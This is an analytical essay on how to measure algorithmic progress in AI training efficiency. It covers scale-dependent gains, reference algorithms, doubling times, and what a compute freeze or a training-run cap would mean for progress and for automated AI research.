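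The rates vary greatly, but they don't rise steadily with the score. The two fastest rates, at scores of 25 and 45, each have much slower rates on both sides. The last three lines run through only two models released less than two months apart, so they provide almost no evidence about a yearly rate. However, Scher found that higher scores seemed to have higher rates when the thresholds were one point apart.

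The 30,000× figure shows how a short record can produce an absurd rate. The fitted line falls about 330-fold in under seven months, which extrapolates to 30,000-fold over a year. The record begins with xAI's Grok 3, followed about a week later by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated compute was roughly ten times lower. As Scher says, algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 still gives more than 3,000× a year, so that model explains only part of the high rate.

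Scher's headline figure of about 60× comes from averaging the logarithms of these rates, with subjective weights and no weight on scores of 50 or more. Removing the threshold of 45 lowers the figure to about 25×, and also removing the threshold of 25 lowers it to 17×. The median of all twelve rates is 16×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60× a year as the range of historical estimates. The upper end of that range depends heavily on the threshold of 45.

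The rates are just as sensitive to the compute estimates. When Scher kept only the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident", the rate at a score of 10 fell from 70× to 1.15×. Including even the least certain estimates raised the rate at a score of 50 from 2× to more than 10¹⁶×.

The lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 all begin with GPT-4. It scores 21.5 and is the first model in the data to pass any of these levels, because weaker predecessors lack a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 and came out months earlier, but it has no usable compute estimate. If it took less compute than GPT-4, which seems very likely, the line for a score of 5 starts too high and falls too steeply. This would partly hide any real tendency for progress to be faster at harder levels.

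Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the results. He argued that both developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so their models were easy to catch up with. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got a weighted average of 44× and the same median of 16×. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still saw the huge spread between thresholds as a sign of an unreliable method. He seems right about comparisons between levels. Scher's data make a rate well above 3× a year plausible, but they can't show that progress is faster at one score than at another.

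### A shift or a change of slope

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a different measure of performance. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. It then relates this score C to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

In the main analysis, the measured rate is the same at every capability level C. The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Only b changes, which moves the whole line without changing its slope. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k), which does not depend on C. With the paper's central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, this is about 6× a year.

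If progress raises k instead, the new line is steeper and crosses the old one at some capability C₀. Solving both equations for compute and dividing gives

gain = exp[(C − C₀) · (1/k_old − 1/k_new)]

which grows exponentially with capability. Suppose k rises by a fifth, from 0.168 to 0.202. One unit above the crossing, the gain is 2.7×, and two units above it is 7.3×. A unit is a little less than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

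In the paper's appendix, the team proposes to tell the two cases apart by checking whether capability rises more at large fixed budgets than at small ones. They had too little data to do this properly, but they include some direct observations.

The first set holds capability fixed, in overlapping bands 0.3 units wide with 6 to 12 models each. The compute needed fell by 3× to 5× a year in the two lowest bands, 300× to 400× in the next two, 10× to 40× in the following four, and 2× in the two highest. The median was about 10×. A single change of slope can't explain rates that first rise and then fall. The width of the bands also adds noise, because with a k of 0.168, a model at the bottom of a band needs about a sixth of the compute of one at the top, even if both use the same methods.

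The second set holds compute fixed and gives weak evidence that the rate depends on scale. Across 19 budgets, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. The median is 0.3 for the nine budgets below 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.6 for the ten above it. But neighboring budgets share models, and the two largest have only three models each. The result also assumes that a unit of capability means the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Comparing compute at a fixed capability doesn't need that assumption, because two models with equal scores would still have equal scores if the scale were stretched.

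The slopes of individual model families suggest the opposite. The paper estimates k at 0.18, 0.20 and then 0.12 for three generations of Meta's Llama models. If these estimates are right, Llama 3.1 has the flattest line, and its gain over Llama 2 would shrink 28-fold with each unit of capability. The team could not explain the low value and was suspicious of it. Each family has only four models, so these slopes are poor evidence for either view.

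The team considers its direct observations less reliable than the main estimate. In an extreme example from a footnote, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Treating this as a month of algorithmic progress would imply an improvement by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

### Other causes of different rates

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses scores about 25 percent, so a tiny model may pass a threshold just above 25 percent by luck. Errors in the answer key can make a perfect score impossible, however much compute a developer uses.

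Scores become less informative well before they reach a benchmark's floor or ceiling. The Rosetta Stone paper models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of capability, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. For a benchmark with the same spread of difficulty as WinoGrande, and a k of 0.168, an error of one percentage point is equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 in compute at a score of 50 percent and about 3.5 at 95 percent. The fixed-threshold method keeps only the models that reach the threshold with the least compute, so it tends to select models whose errors make them look efficient. More noise near the ceiling can therefore look like faster progress at hard levels.

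The compute figure for a distilled model, such as DistilBERT, usually leaves out the training of the larger model it imitates. Distillation is easiest at performance levels that some larger model has already passed, so it should speed up measured progress more at lower levels than at the frontier. Scher includes distilled models on purpose, since they are a real way to reach an old level with less compute. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes them from its main analysis, but adding them back changes the central rate only from about 6× to 5×. This small change doesn't rule out a larger effect, because developers often don't disclose distillation and some distilled models probably remain in the 6× figure.

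Reasoning models use more compute to answer a question because they generate longer answers, and a comparison of training compute ignores this. Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and a smaller Qwen3 reasoning model released 7.5 months later. The newer model did better with an eleventh of the training compute, but it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that this cost $38 instead of $3.40. The longer answers don't explain the whole saving in training compute, because the two models were also about equally capable before the training that turned them into assistants. But if long reasoning helps most on difficult questions, it will make progress look faster at high scores.

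The Artificial Analysis index includes tests of using software tools, and older models score lower on these partly because hardly any developer trained for such tasks in 2023. The best models can gain few points on older tests such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, so a high index score depends more on the newer skills. Part of the measured progress at that level is therefore a change in what developers try to teach.

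Epoch AI's *LLM Inference Price Trends* found that the price of using a language model with a given level of performance fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level. The fastest declines were all recent, so the effect of the level is again hard to separate from the effect of the period. The 900× figure appears to be the rate for matching GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions, which is based on four models released within seven months.

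Harder tasks don't always get cheaper faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5× a year on MATH-500, but only 3.2× a year on the harder AIME 2024. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference* reports that prices for models with open licenses fell more slowly than prices for all models together, and at rates that differed much less between quality levels. Some of the apparent dependence on performance therefore probably comes from competition and how companies set prices.

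## Can one doubling time describe algorithmic progress?

A measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of models in which a developer trains a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same recipe but more compute. In the revised version of the paper, efficiency in this series grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, doubling every 17 months, but doesn't grow when measured against dense transformers.

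The table covers three such years, starting from the revised total of 3,360× at the 2023 frontier. Compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which is the revised paper's growth rate for the compute frontier.

| Year | Compute of the run (FLOP) | A dense transformer would need | Gain | An LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² | 2× | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 3,360× |
| 2024 | 5.3 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2× | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 5,480× |
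| 2025 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 2× | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 8,930× |

Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts transformer is twice as efficient as a dense transformer at every scale. Its efficiency gain over the LSTM is a power law in the transformer's compute.

If compute grows by a factor g each year, this gain grows each year by a factor of

g^(α_new/α_old − 1)

With the LSTM's exponent of 0.067, that comes to 59 percent a year for the historical transformer (exponent 0.089) and 73 percent for the modern one (0.093), so the published 63 percent is approximate. The formula has no term for the date or for new inventions. If the developer only doubled compute each year, the same recipe would show progress of 26 to 31 percent a year.

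The zero in the example depends on the constant 2× gain, which Forethought disputes. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, a sparse design's gain grows 26 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the series would show progress of about 15 percent a year against dense transformers. If one instead uses the mixture-of-experts recipe as its own reference, its gain is 1× every year by definition.

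The historical record has the same ambiguity, if the revised paper's extrapolations are right. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77× at the compute frontier of 2017, and the gain of the best recipe was 3,360× at the frontier of 2023. That is a 44-fold increase in six years, or a doubling every 13 months. Measured against the 2017 transformer, the gain by 2023 was only about 2.6×, a doubling every 52 months. The difference, a factor of about 17, is the growth of the original transformer's advantage over the LSTM. (With the higher estimate for the design changes, from individual training curves, the 52 months become 30. Neither figure includes better data.)

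With some references, progress seems to go backward for a while. Suppose that compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, and that a developer who always divides it in the best way is compared with a reference run that follows the Kaplan rule. The developer's gain over this reference shrinks by about 18 percent a year between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and grows by about 56 percent a year between 10²² and 10²³, even though the developer's method never changes. Part of the early decline is an artifact of how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, but the later growth is real if the loss formula is right.

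### A trend that continues without inventions

Gundlach and colleagues stress that their point is about what the trend measures, not the risk that it will stop. A forecaster who saw the three years in the table and predicted another 63 percent for 2026, for a gain of about 14,600× over the LSTM, would be right. Yet reproducing the 2023 model in 2026 would still take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, because the recipe is the same.

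The usual definition of a doubling time doesn't work here, because it treats "efficiency doubles" and "the compute needed for a fixed result halves" as equivalent. They are equivalent when a gain is the same at every scale. In the example, however, efficiency relative to the LSTM doubles every 17 months, while the compute needed for any fixed result never falls.

The growing gain is real. The transformer becomes more valuable as training compute grows, so anyone who kept training LSTMs would fall further behind each year. According to Forethought, the mistake is to count the growing advantage of one old innovation as a series of new ones.

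### When a single rate is exact

A single rate describes progress exactly if capability depends only on compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A, and A depends only on the date t:

capability = F(A(t) × C)

Methods that are ten times more efficient then have the same effect as ten times more compute, at every budget and for every developer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the usual way of estimating A with how economists measure productivity. Economists work out how much output should have grown given the growth in capital and labor, and attribute the rest to better technology. Similarly, A is estimated as the growth in capability that compute can't explain.

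*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates a rate in this way. It measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The calculation is

growth of A = (growth of the time horizon) / e − (growth of compute)

where all growth rates are logarithmic and e is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each extra percent of compute. The result is about 3.5× a year. The formula applies the same e to compute and to better methods, at every scale. The estimate of e comes from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and the paper warns that the result may not hold more widely.

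*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how much the estimated rate of progress can depend on which model family supplies this slope. Using the same record of frontier models, the paper estimates that the compute needed for a given capability fell 5× a year with the slope of the first Llama models, 4× with that of Llama 2, and 20× with that of Llama 3.1. Its central figure of 6× comes from averaging the three slopes, and the team acknowledges that the true rate might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

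### Which change does one count first?

People often ask how much of AI's progress came from algorithms and how much from compute. If the gains from algorithms depend on compute scale, the answer depends on which change one counts first.

The table covers four runs, with an LSTM and a historical transformer each trained at the frontier compute budgets of 2017 and 2023. For each run, it gives the compute an LSTM would need to match the result, according to the revised paper's published fits.

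| | Budget of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Transformer | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

From the top left to the bottom right, effective compute grows about 9.1-million-fold. Switching to the transformer first contributes 78×, and then raising the budget contributes 117,000×. Raising the budget first contributes 6,500×, and then switching contributes 1,400×. On a log scale, the algorithm's share of the growth is 27 percent in the first order and 45 percent in the second.

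Both calculations are correct. A factor of about 18 arises only when a developer has both the transformer and the large budget, and it is included in the gain from whichever change one counts last. If the transformer's gain were 78× at both budgets, this factor would be 1 and the order wouldn't matter.

Measured in transformer units, effective compute grows only about 174,000-fold, because the small LSTM run is equivalent to a transformer run of about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The shares stay at 27 and 45 percent, since changing the unit raises every factor to the same power.

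*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose both start at 10. Raising A alone to 100 doesn't change capability, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 10. Raising T alone to 100 makes capability 10 times higher, and raising both makes it 100 times higher. Algorithms therefore contribute nothing if we count their improvement first, and half of the total gain on a log scale if we count it last.

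A compromise is to average over the possible orders, which gives the transformer 36 percent in the earlier example. Economists call this the Shapley value. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, apply the same rule to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their formula relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer. But it gives each period the same effect on effective compute at every budget, so it cannot represent a method that becomes more valuable with scale. The averaging deals only with overlap between these factors, such as when some developers use more compute than others.

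The shares also depend on which models are tracked. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while progress shared by all developers multiplied effective compute by only 7.5. But among major developers, the training compute of the smallest models that reach a normalized score of 15 percent fell 50-fold, so better methods must account for all of that improvement.

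### The same problem in a price index

Statisticians face a similar choice when they measure inflation. Suppose a household buys 10 kilograms of rice and 10 bus tickets, at a dollar each. Later, rice costs two dollars, tickets still cost one, and the household buys 5 kilograms of rice and 20 tickets. The old basket has risen from $20 to $30, or 50 percent. The new basket would have cost $25 at the old prices and now costs $30, a rise of 20 percent. Both figures are correct, but an inflation rate has a definite meaning only if one knows the basket. Similarly, the measured gain from the transformer has a definite meaning only if one knows the compute budget at which it is valued.

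Many price indexes avoid a permanent base year by updating the basket regularly and multiplying the changes. Algorithmic progress can be measured similarly by valuing each innovation at the compute budget developers had when they adopted it. The transformer then counts as 78× and the later changes as 2.6×, which multiply to about 200× by 2023, compared with 3,360× in the revised sum. The rest of the 3,360× counts as the effect of compute.

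This approach is useful for measuring how much developers gained when they changed their methods, but it would make a field that was slower to discover the transformer seem to have made more algorithmic progress. If developers had switched to the transformer three years later, at about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the switch would have counted as a gain of about 330×.

### The defense of a single rate

None of this makes a single rate useless. Suppose that compute grows by a factor g each year, that new scale-invariant innovations multiply efficiency by h each year, and that the advantage of an older innovation grows as C^p. The total gain then grows each year by a factor of

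h × g^p

which is constant as long as g, h and p are. Scale dependence is therefore compatible with a perfectly steady doubling time along the path that developers actually took. In the revised figures for 2017 to 2023, h is about 1.17 and g^p about 1.60, for a total of 1.88× a year against the LSTM. Someone who expects compute and methods to keep growing as they have needs only the total, and doesn't have to know how much came from each part.

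Some evidence supports such regularity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with similar halving times. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies 8 months, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, implies 6 months, and the figure of about 3× a year that *The Price of Progress* derives from the falling prices of open models implies 7½ months. The time-horizon calculation gives 3.5× a year. The 7.5× that Mertens and colleagues found is also roughly 3.5× a year, measured from the middle of their first release period to the middle of their last.

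In Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress, Anson Ho doubts that such agreement is a coincidence. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute. Given how scores rise with compute among GPT models, this implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Ho sees a decent case for progress of several times a year but considers the evidence too shoddy to support a confident figure.

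The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The same newsletter lists central estimates from 3× to 20× a year, so the agreement partly reflects choosing the closest matches. The underlying data also come from a period when budgets grew as methods improved, so the estimates could agree on the rate of progress over that period whether or not gains depend on scale.

A frontier rate can also mislead anyone who isn't on that path. A university group with a fixed budget benefits from h but not from g^p. In the revised figures, its methods would improve by 17 percent a year, compared with a frontier rate of 88 percent against the LSTM.

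### A reference that still matters

One proposal is to measure how much each older innovation contributes to the models developers want to train now, rather than measuring progress against the methods of a distant year. Gains from different years multiply only if they apply to the same model. For example, if one year's gain comes from a data filter that helps only small models, and the next year's comes from a method that helps only large models, no model gets both gains.

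Researchers would train the older and newer recipes on the same text and compare them on a result that current developers care about. For each recipe, they would use the best split of compute between model size and amount of text, even if nobody knew that split when the recipe was new. They would also fully lower the learning rate by the end of each run, since an apparent gain midway through training can disappear by the end.

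This would remove much of the growth that comes only from an outdated reference. Its practical effect is less clear, because the largest known improvements, such as the transformer and the better division of compute, still help at larger scales. The choice of a relevant result can also go out of date. If models learn most of their useful abilities through reinforcement learning, a gain in pretraining loss will matter less, and researchers will have to remeasure older innovations.

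### What a usable rate must state

A rate needs a named reference algorithm, since this choice alone changes the doubling time for 2017 to 2023 from 13 months to 52.

A doubling time also needs a compute or performance level. From the first version's figures, Forethought calculates a doubling every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 if compute follows the frontier, and every 13 months if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. When the level is a compute budget, one must also specify which model's compute it refers to. With the historical transformer's exponent and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the gain over the LSTM doubles every 18 months if the budget is the transformer's compute and every 24 months if it is the LSTM's.

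Even within one study, estimates vary with the benchmark used and the models followed. Mertens and colleagues estimate shared progress at 7.5× on MMLU-Pro and 11× on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. The Rosetta Stone paper reports a rate of 6× a year for the most capable models at each date and 9× a year for those that use compute most efficiently.

Finally, the doubling time depends on the start and end dates chosen. Measured against the LSTM, it is about 6 months for a period that starts just before the 2017 switch to the transformer and ends in 2023, but 13 months if the period starts just after the switch.

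A doubling time can be stated completely, but only with several qualifications. Between 2017 and 2023, the transformer's gain over a one-layer LSTM doubled roughly every 13 months, with the transformer's compute set at each year's frontier (2 × 10¹⁸ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP). This gain was measured by loss on web text and extrapolated from runs below about 10¹⁸ FLOP.

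## What would happen to algorithmic progress if compute stopped growing?

In August 2026, the research organization Forethought compared two scenarios using figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. If training compute follows the frontier, the best recipe in 2025 is 21,400 times as efficient as an LSTM. If compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it is only 155 times as efficient. Over the eight years from 2017, efficiency doubles every 7 months in the first scenario and every 13 months in the second. The revised fits give gains of about 8,900× and 160×, which hardly changes either doubling time.

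The 13-month doubling time is an average over uneven progress. About 5.9 of the 7.3 doublings in the 155× gain come from the one-time switch to the transformer. The remaining methods contribute about 2.6×, a doubling time of almost six years. Counted from 2012, the first year of the 22,000× estimate, the 155× gain is one doubling every 21 months.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about a freeze than it seems. Progress looks slower in the second history because its compute budget is small, not because it is fixed. Both totals compare the same recipe with an LSTM, one at 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the other at 10¹⁸. If compute had stayed at 2 × 10²³ FLOP since 2017, the total would still be 21,400× and the doubling time 7 months.

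If compute budgets stopped growing today, only new methods or better data could bring further gains. The evidence is mixed on how quickly such gains arrive at a fixed scale. The constant-gain innovations in the revised sum doubled efficiency only every 52 months between 2017 and 2023, but that sum leaves out gains from better data. The experiment with seven years of model recipes and datasets included those gains, and in it efficiency doubled every 18 months at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

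*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a much faster rate, with algorithmic progress cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by half every 9 months. But faster chips and better engineering also shorten training. In Byrnes's rough breakdown of a similar 600-fold saving, learning algorithms and data accounted for only a factor of 40.

### A model with a ceiling

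An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows formally how a compute freeze could stop progress. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms keep raising capability even if T stops growing. In the appendix's extreme case, capability is min(A, T) × T, so with T fixed, it stops rising once A reaches T. If T is stuck at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but raising A further does nothing.

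The second model also shows how growth in compute can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers already have better algorithms than their compute can exploit, so that A is larger than T and capability equals T². Someone who believes the first model would calculate algorithmic quality as capability divided by compute, which gives T. This estimate would rise exactly as fast as compute, even if nobody had improved an algorithm, and would stop rising when compute stopped growing.

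No real method is known to have such a sharp ceiling, so the model is useful mainly as a limiting case.

The same appendix offers another explanation for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers may have discovered methods that suit large compute budgets because budgets were growing, an effect economists call directed technical change. A developer who expects several times more compute next year has more reason to look for methods that will work well at that scale than to perfect small training runs. Nobody could have tested methods that needed far more compute than existed. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of a fixed budget, as academic groups already do to some extent.

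Academic groups provide a partial test of this idea, because they have long had strong reasons to make small runs efficient. Gundlach and colleagues measured modest gains in small models, which suggests that methods for making small runs efficient are hard to find. But that evidence covers few innovations and ends in 2023, and the largest developers have never had to put most of their effort into the problem.

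### Compute for experiments

A freeze could also slow the search for new methods, since researchers need compute to try them out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* builds this into its forecast with a standard economic model of ideas:

yearly improvement in A = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The growth rate of A is E^λ / A^β, where E is the compute available for experiments, λ sets how much additional compute helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As A rises, growth slows unless E rises too.

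If β is 1 and efficiency was tripling every year when experimental compute stopped growing, the next five years would bring a gain of about 6.5×, compared with 243× at the old pace. Each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. This slowdown would happen even if every method gave the same gain at every scale, so it is a separate reason to expect a compute freeze to slow progress.

The model assumes experimental compute is the only bottleneck. If more researchers, human or AI, could make up for missing experiments, the slowdown would be milder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the one attempt to estimate this trade-off inconclusive.

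The effect of a freeze depends heavily on whether it applies to all compute or only to the largest training runs. According to an estimate cited in the same paper, final training runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A limit on the size of a run would leave most of the other 90 percent available for experiments.

But those experiments might miss the most valuable methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method can look modest at small scale, or even make results worse, so a limit on compute would make such a method both harder to discover and less useful. Conversely, a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 says in Anson Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI that many changes look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

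### AI that automates AI research

Progress at fixed compute is especially important because AI systems may take over AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve algorithms, which leads to more capable systems that improve algorithms even faster, all without more compute. Estimates of whether this could happen rely heavily on past rates of progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a condition for progress to keep accelerating on its own:

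(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. The third factor, estimated from how capability rises with compute, is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 percent.

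This threshold depends heavily on the rate of past progress one credits to research. The next table varies only that rate, using other values the paper cites.

| Yearly gain credited to research | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 1.00 | 15% |
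| 10× (Ho's newsletter) | 2.10 | 7% |

The paper uses engineers' reports of a fourfold speedup to calculate an actual rise of about 9 percent per point between February 2025 and spring 2026. This rise is below the threshold with three of these rates and above it with the fourth. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but it expects research to keep becoming more responsive to capability.

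Scale dependence also casts doubt on the third factor. The paper estimates it by assuming that better algorithms raise capability exactly as much as more compute does. In the model with a ceiling, this assumption fails completely once A exceeds T, because doubling compute then quadruples capability while doubling A does nothing. An estimate based on compute would therefore be high even though better algorithms no longer helped.

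All this suggests that automated research at fixed compute would progress more slowly than past trends imply. But Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute opens up methods that were useless below it, past progress is a poor guide to how many methods remain. Researchers working with 10³² FLOP might find many methods that were unavailable at 10²⁷. A method that gives a 3× gain today could give 100× if someone discovers it later, when compute budgets are larger.

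The first argument is about automated research that starts from a given level of compute and cannot go beyond it, while the second is about what researchers might find if compute first grew much further. The second has less evidence because nobody can count undiscovered methods. Forethought supports it partly with analogies, such as the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do much that other prim
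ates' brains cannot.

After looking into the evidence, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but doesn't think compute bottlenecks are strong enough to rule it out. Ho thinks earlier analyses underestimated the rate of progress, which made an explosion look less likely, but also credited research with gains that came from larger training runs. Ho puts the chance of something like a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year at about 15 percent.

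Automated researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding many scale-invariant improvements, or a method whose advantage grows very steeply. Ho thinks both are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. One possible reply, based on directed technical change, is that people may not have looked hard enough. Ho considers data an important exception, because AI systems might improve themselves largely by building better reinforcement learning environments.

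### Would a cap on training runs hold?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to monitor those above 10²². A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The proposal would also restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year.

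*The Closing Window* argues that such a decline would force governments to keep lowering the cap, and that dangerous models could eventually be trained on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one, control through compute would probably become infeasible.

The table shows how long it would take, at different rates, before a result that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP needed only 10²².

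| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years |
|---|---|
| 60× (top of the range in *The Closing Window*) | 1.1 |
| 3× | 4.2 |
| 1.9× (Forethought's history at 10¹⁸ FLOP) | 7.3 |
| 1.17× (constant-gain innovations only, 2017 to 2023) | 29 |

Forethought argues that estimates of algorithmic progress such as 3× a year are too high for a world in which training compute cannot grow. If so, a compute cap would stay effective for longer than its supporters expect, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

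A good objection to relying on the slower rates is that many fixed-threshold studies find declines faster than 3× a year, even though such studies do not count the transformer's growing advantage as progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found rising capability at fixed training budgets. However, the developers of later models that needed less compute could copy methods tested in larger runs and train on text written by larger models. A cap on everyone would cut off part of that help, but it would not remove the 50 to 100 models that, according to the proposed agreement, had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download.

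Scale dependence could also make a cap fail suddenly. Suppose someone discovered a method that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. By the revised fits, matching a result that took 10¹⁸ FLOP would require about 22 times less compute, and matching one that took 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 680 times less. The larger run would then need only 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the level for monitoring. This calculation extrapolates a long way, and nobody knows whether such a method exists, but a cap based on an average yearly rate of progress would give little protection against one large discovery.

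Sanderson and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Forethought about limits on hardware. Based on their review of published methods and their small nanoGPT experiments, they argue that language models would keep improving even if compute stopped growing, and that restrictions on chips can slow progress but can't stop it. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite export controls on chips. They therefore want governments to pay attention to algorithmic research as well as hardware.

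The DeepSeek-V3 example supports a weaker claim than the one Sanderson and colleagues make. Training the model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed cap, and it uses mixture of experts, which they themselves classify as compute-dependent. Rotary encoding and better normalization show that useful methods for small models exist, but a developer can adopt each of them only once, so they don't show how fast new ones would arrive. Sanderson and colleagues also concede that the largest gains seem to depend on compute and that hardware controls are "not entirely futile". The two groups disagree mostly about how much progress would remain, since Gundlach and colleagues also expect progress to slow rather than stop.

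A government could instead let compute grow and try to slow algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought describes the plan as raising the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress, and doubts that this would work. As compute grows, a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice. If a well-built transformer were 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's budgets, a badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient and would easily beat the LSTM. With larger runs, researchers could discover the next such method with less careful work.

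### Large and small developers

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with large compute budgets. They say that a decade of progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP might amount to only 20×, less than the 32× from Moore's law. The published fits give about 19× if the LSTM has that budget and 36× if the transformer has it, so the algorithmic gain could be smaller or larger than the hardware gain. At the frontier, they describe gains in the tens of thousands, though the revised total for 2023 is 3,360×.

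A larger efficiency gain does not necessarily mean a lasting lead in what models can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer whose training spending grows exponentially with a small developer whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so the small developer's effective compute also grows, but more slowly.

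In an example with invented numbers, hardware improves 1.4× a year, algorithms improve 1.5× a year, and the scaling exponent is 0.09. Two developers start with the same model, but the frontier developer quadruples its spending every year while the other keeps its spending constant. The gap between their losses widens for about eight years, to 37 percent of the original reducible loss. It then shrinks because the frontier model has little reducible loss left to remove, and it falls to 13 percent after 30 years.

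Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, but it may last or grow on a measure without one. For example, the length of task a model can complete rises as a power of compute, so the frontier developer's lead keeps growing. Yet the two developers' models would eventually have almost the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Which developer benefits more therefore depends on whether people value reliability on a fixed task or the ability to do ever longer ones.

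According to Fogelson and colleagues, scale dependence has the same effect as faster growth in the frontier developer's spending, so it doesn't overturn this result. Measured relative to the LSTM, the historical transformer's gain grows roughly as C^0.33, where C is compute, so a fourfold yearly increase in relative spending acts like a 6.3-fold one. The gap can last longer, but if performance is measured on a scale with an upper limit, the leader still has less and less room to improve.

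The small developer in this argument has a fixed dollar budget, which buys more compute every year as hardware improves. It also needs shared algorithmic progress to continue, so it would catch up more slowly if leading developers kept their methods secret. Sanderson and colleagues point to another advantage of size, even for methods that work at every scale. An organization with a lot of compute can run many more small experiments, and automate them more easily, so it may find most of those methods first.

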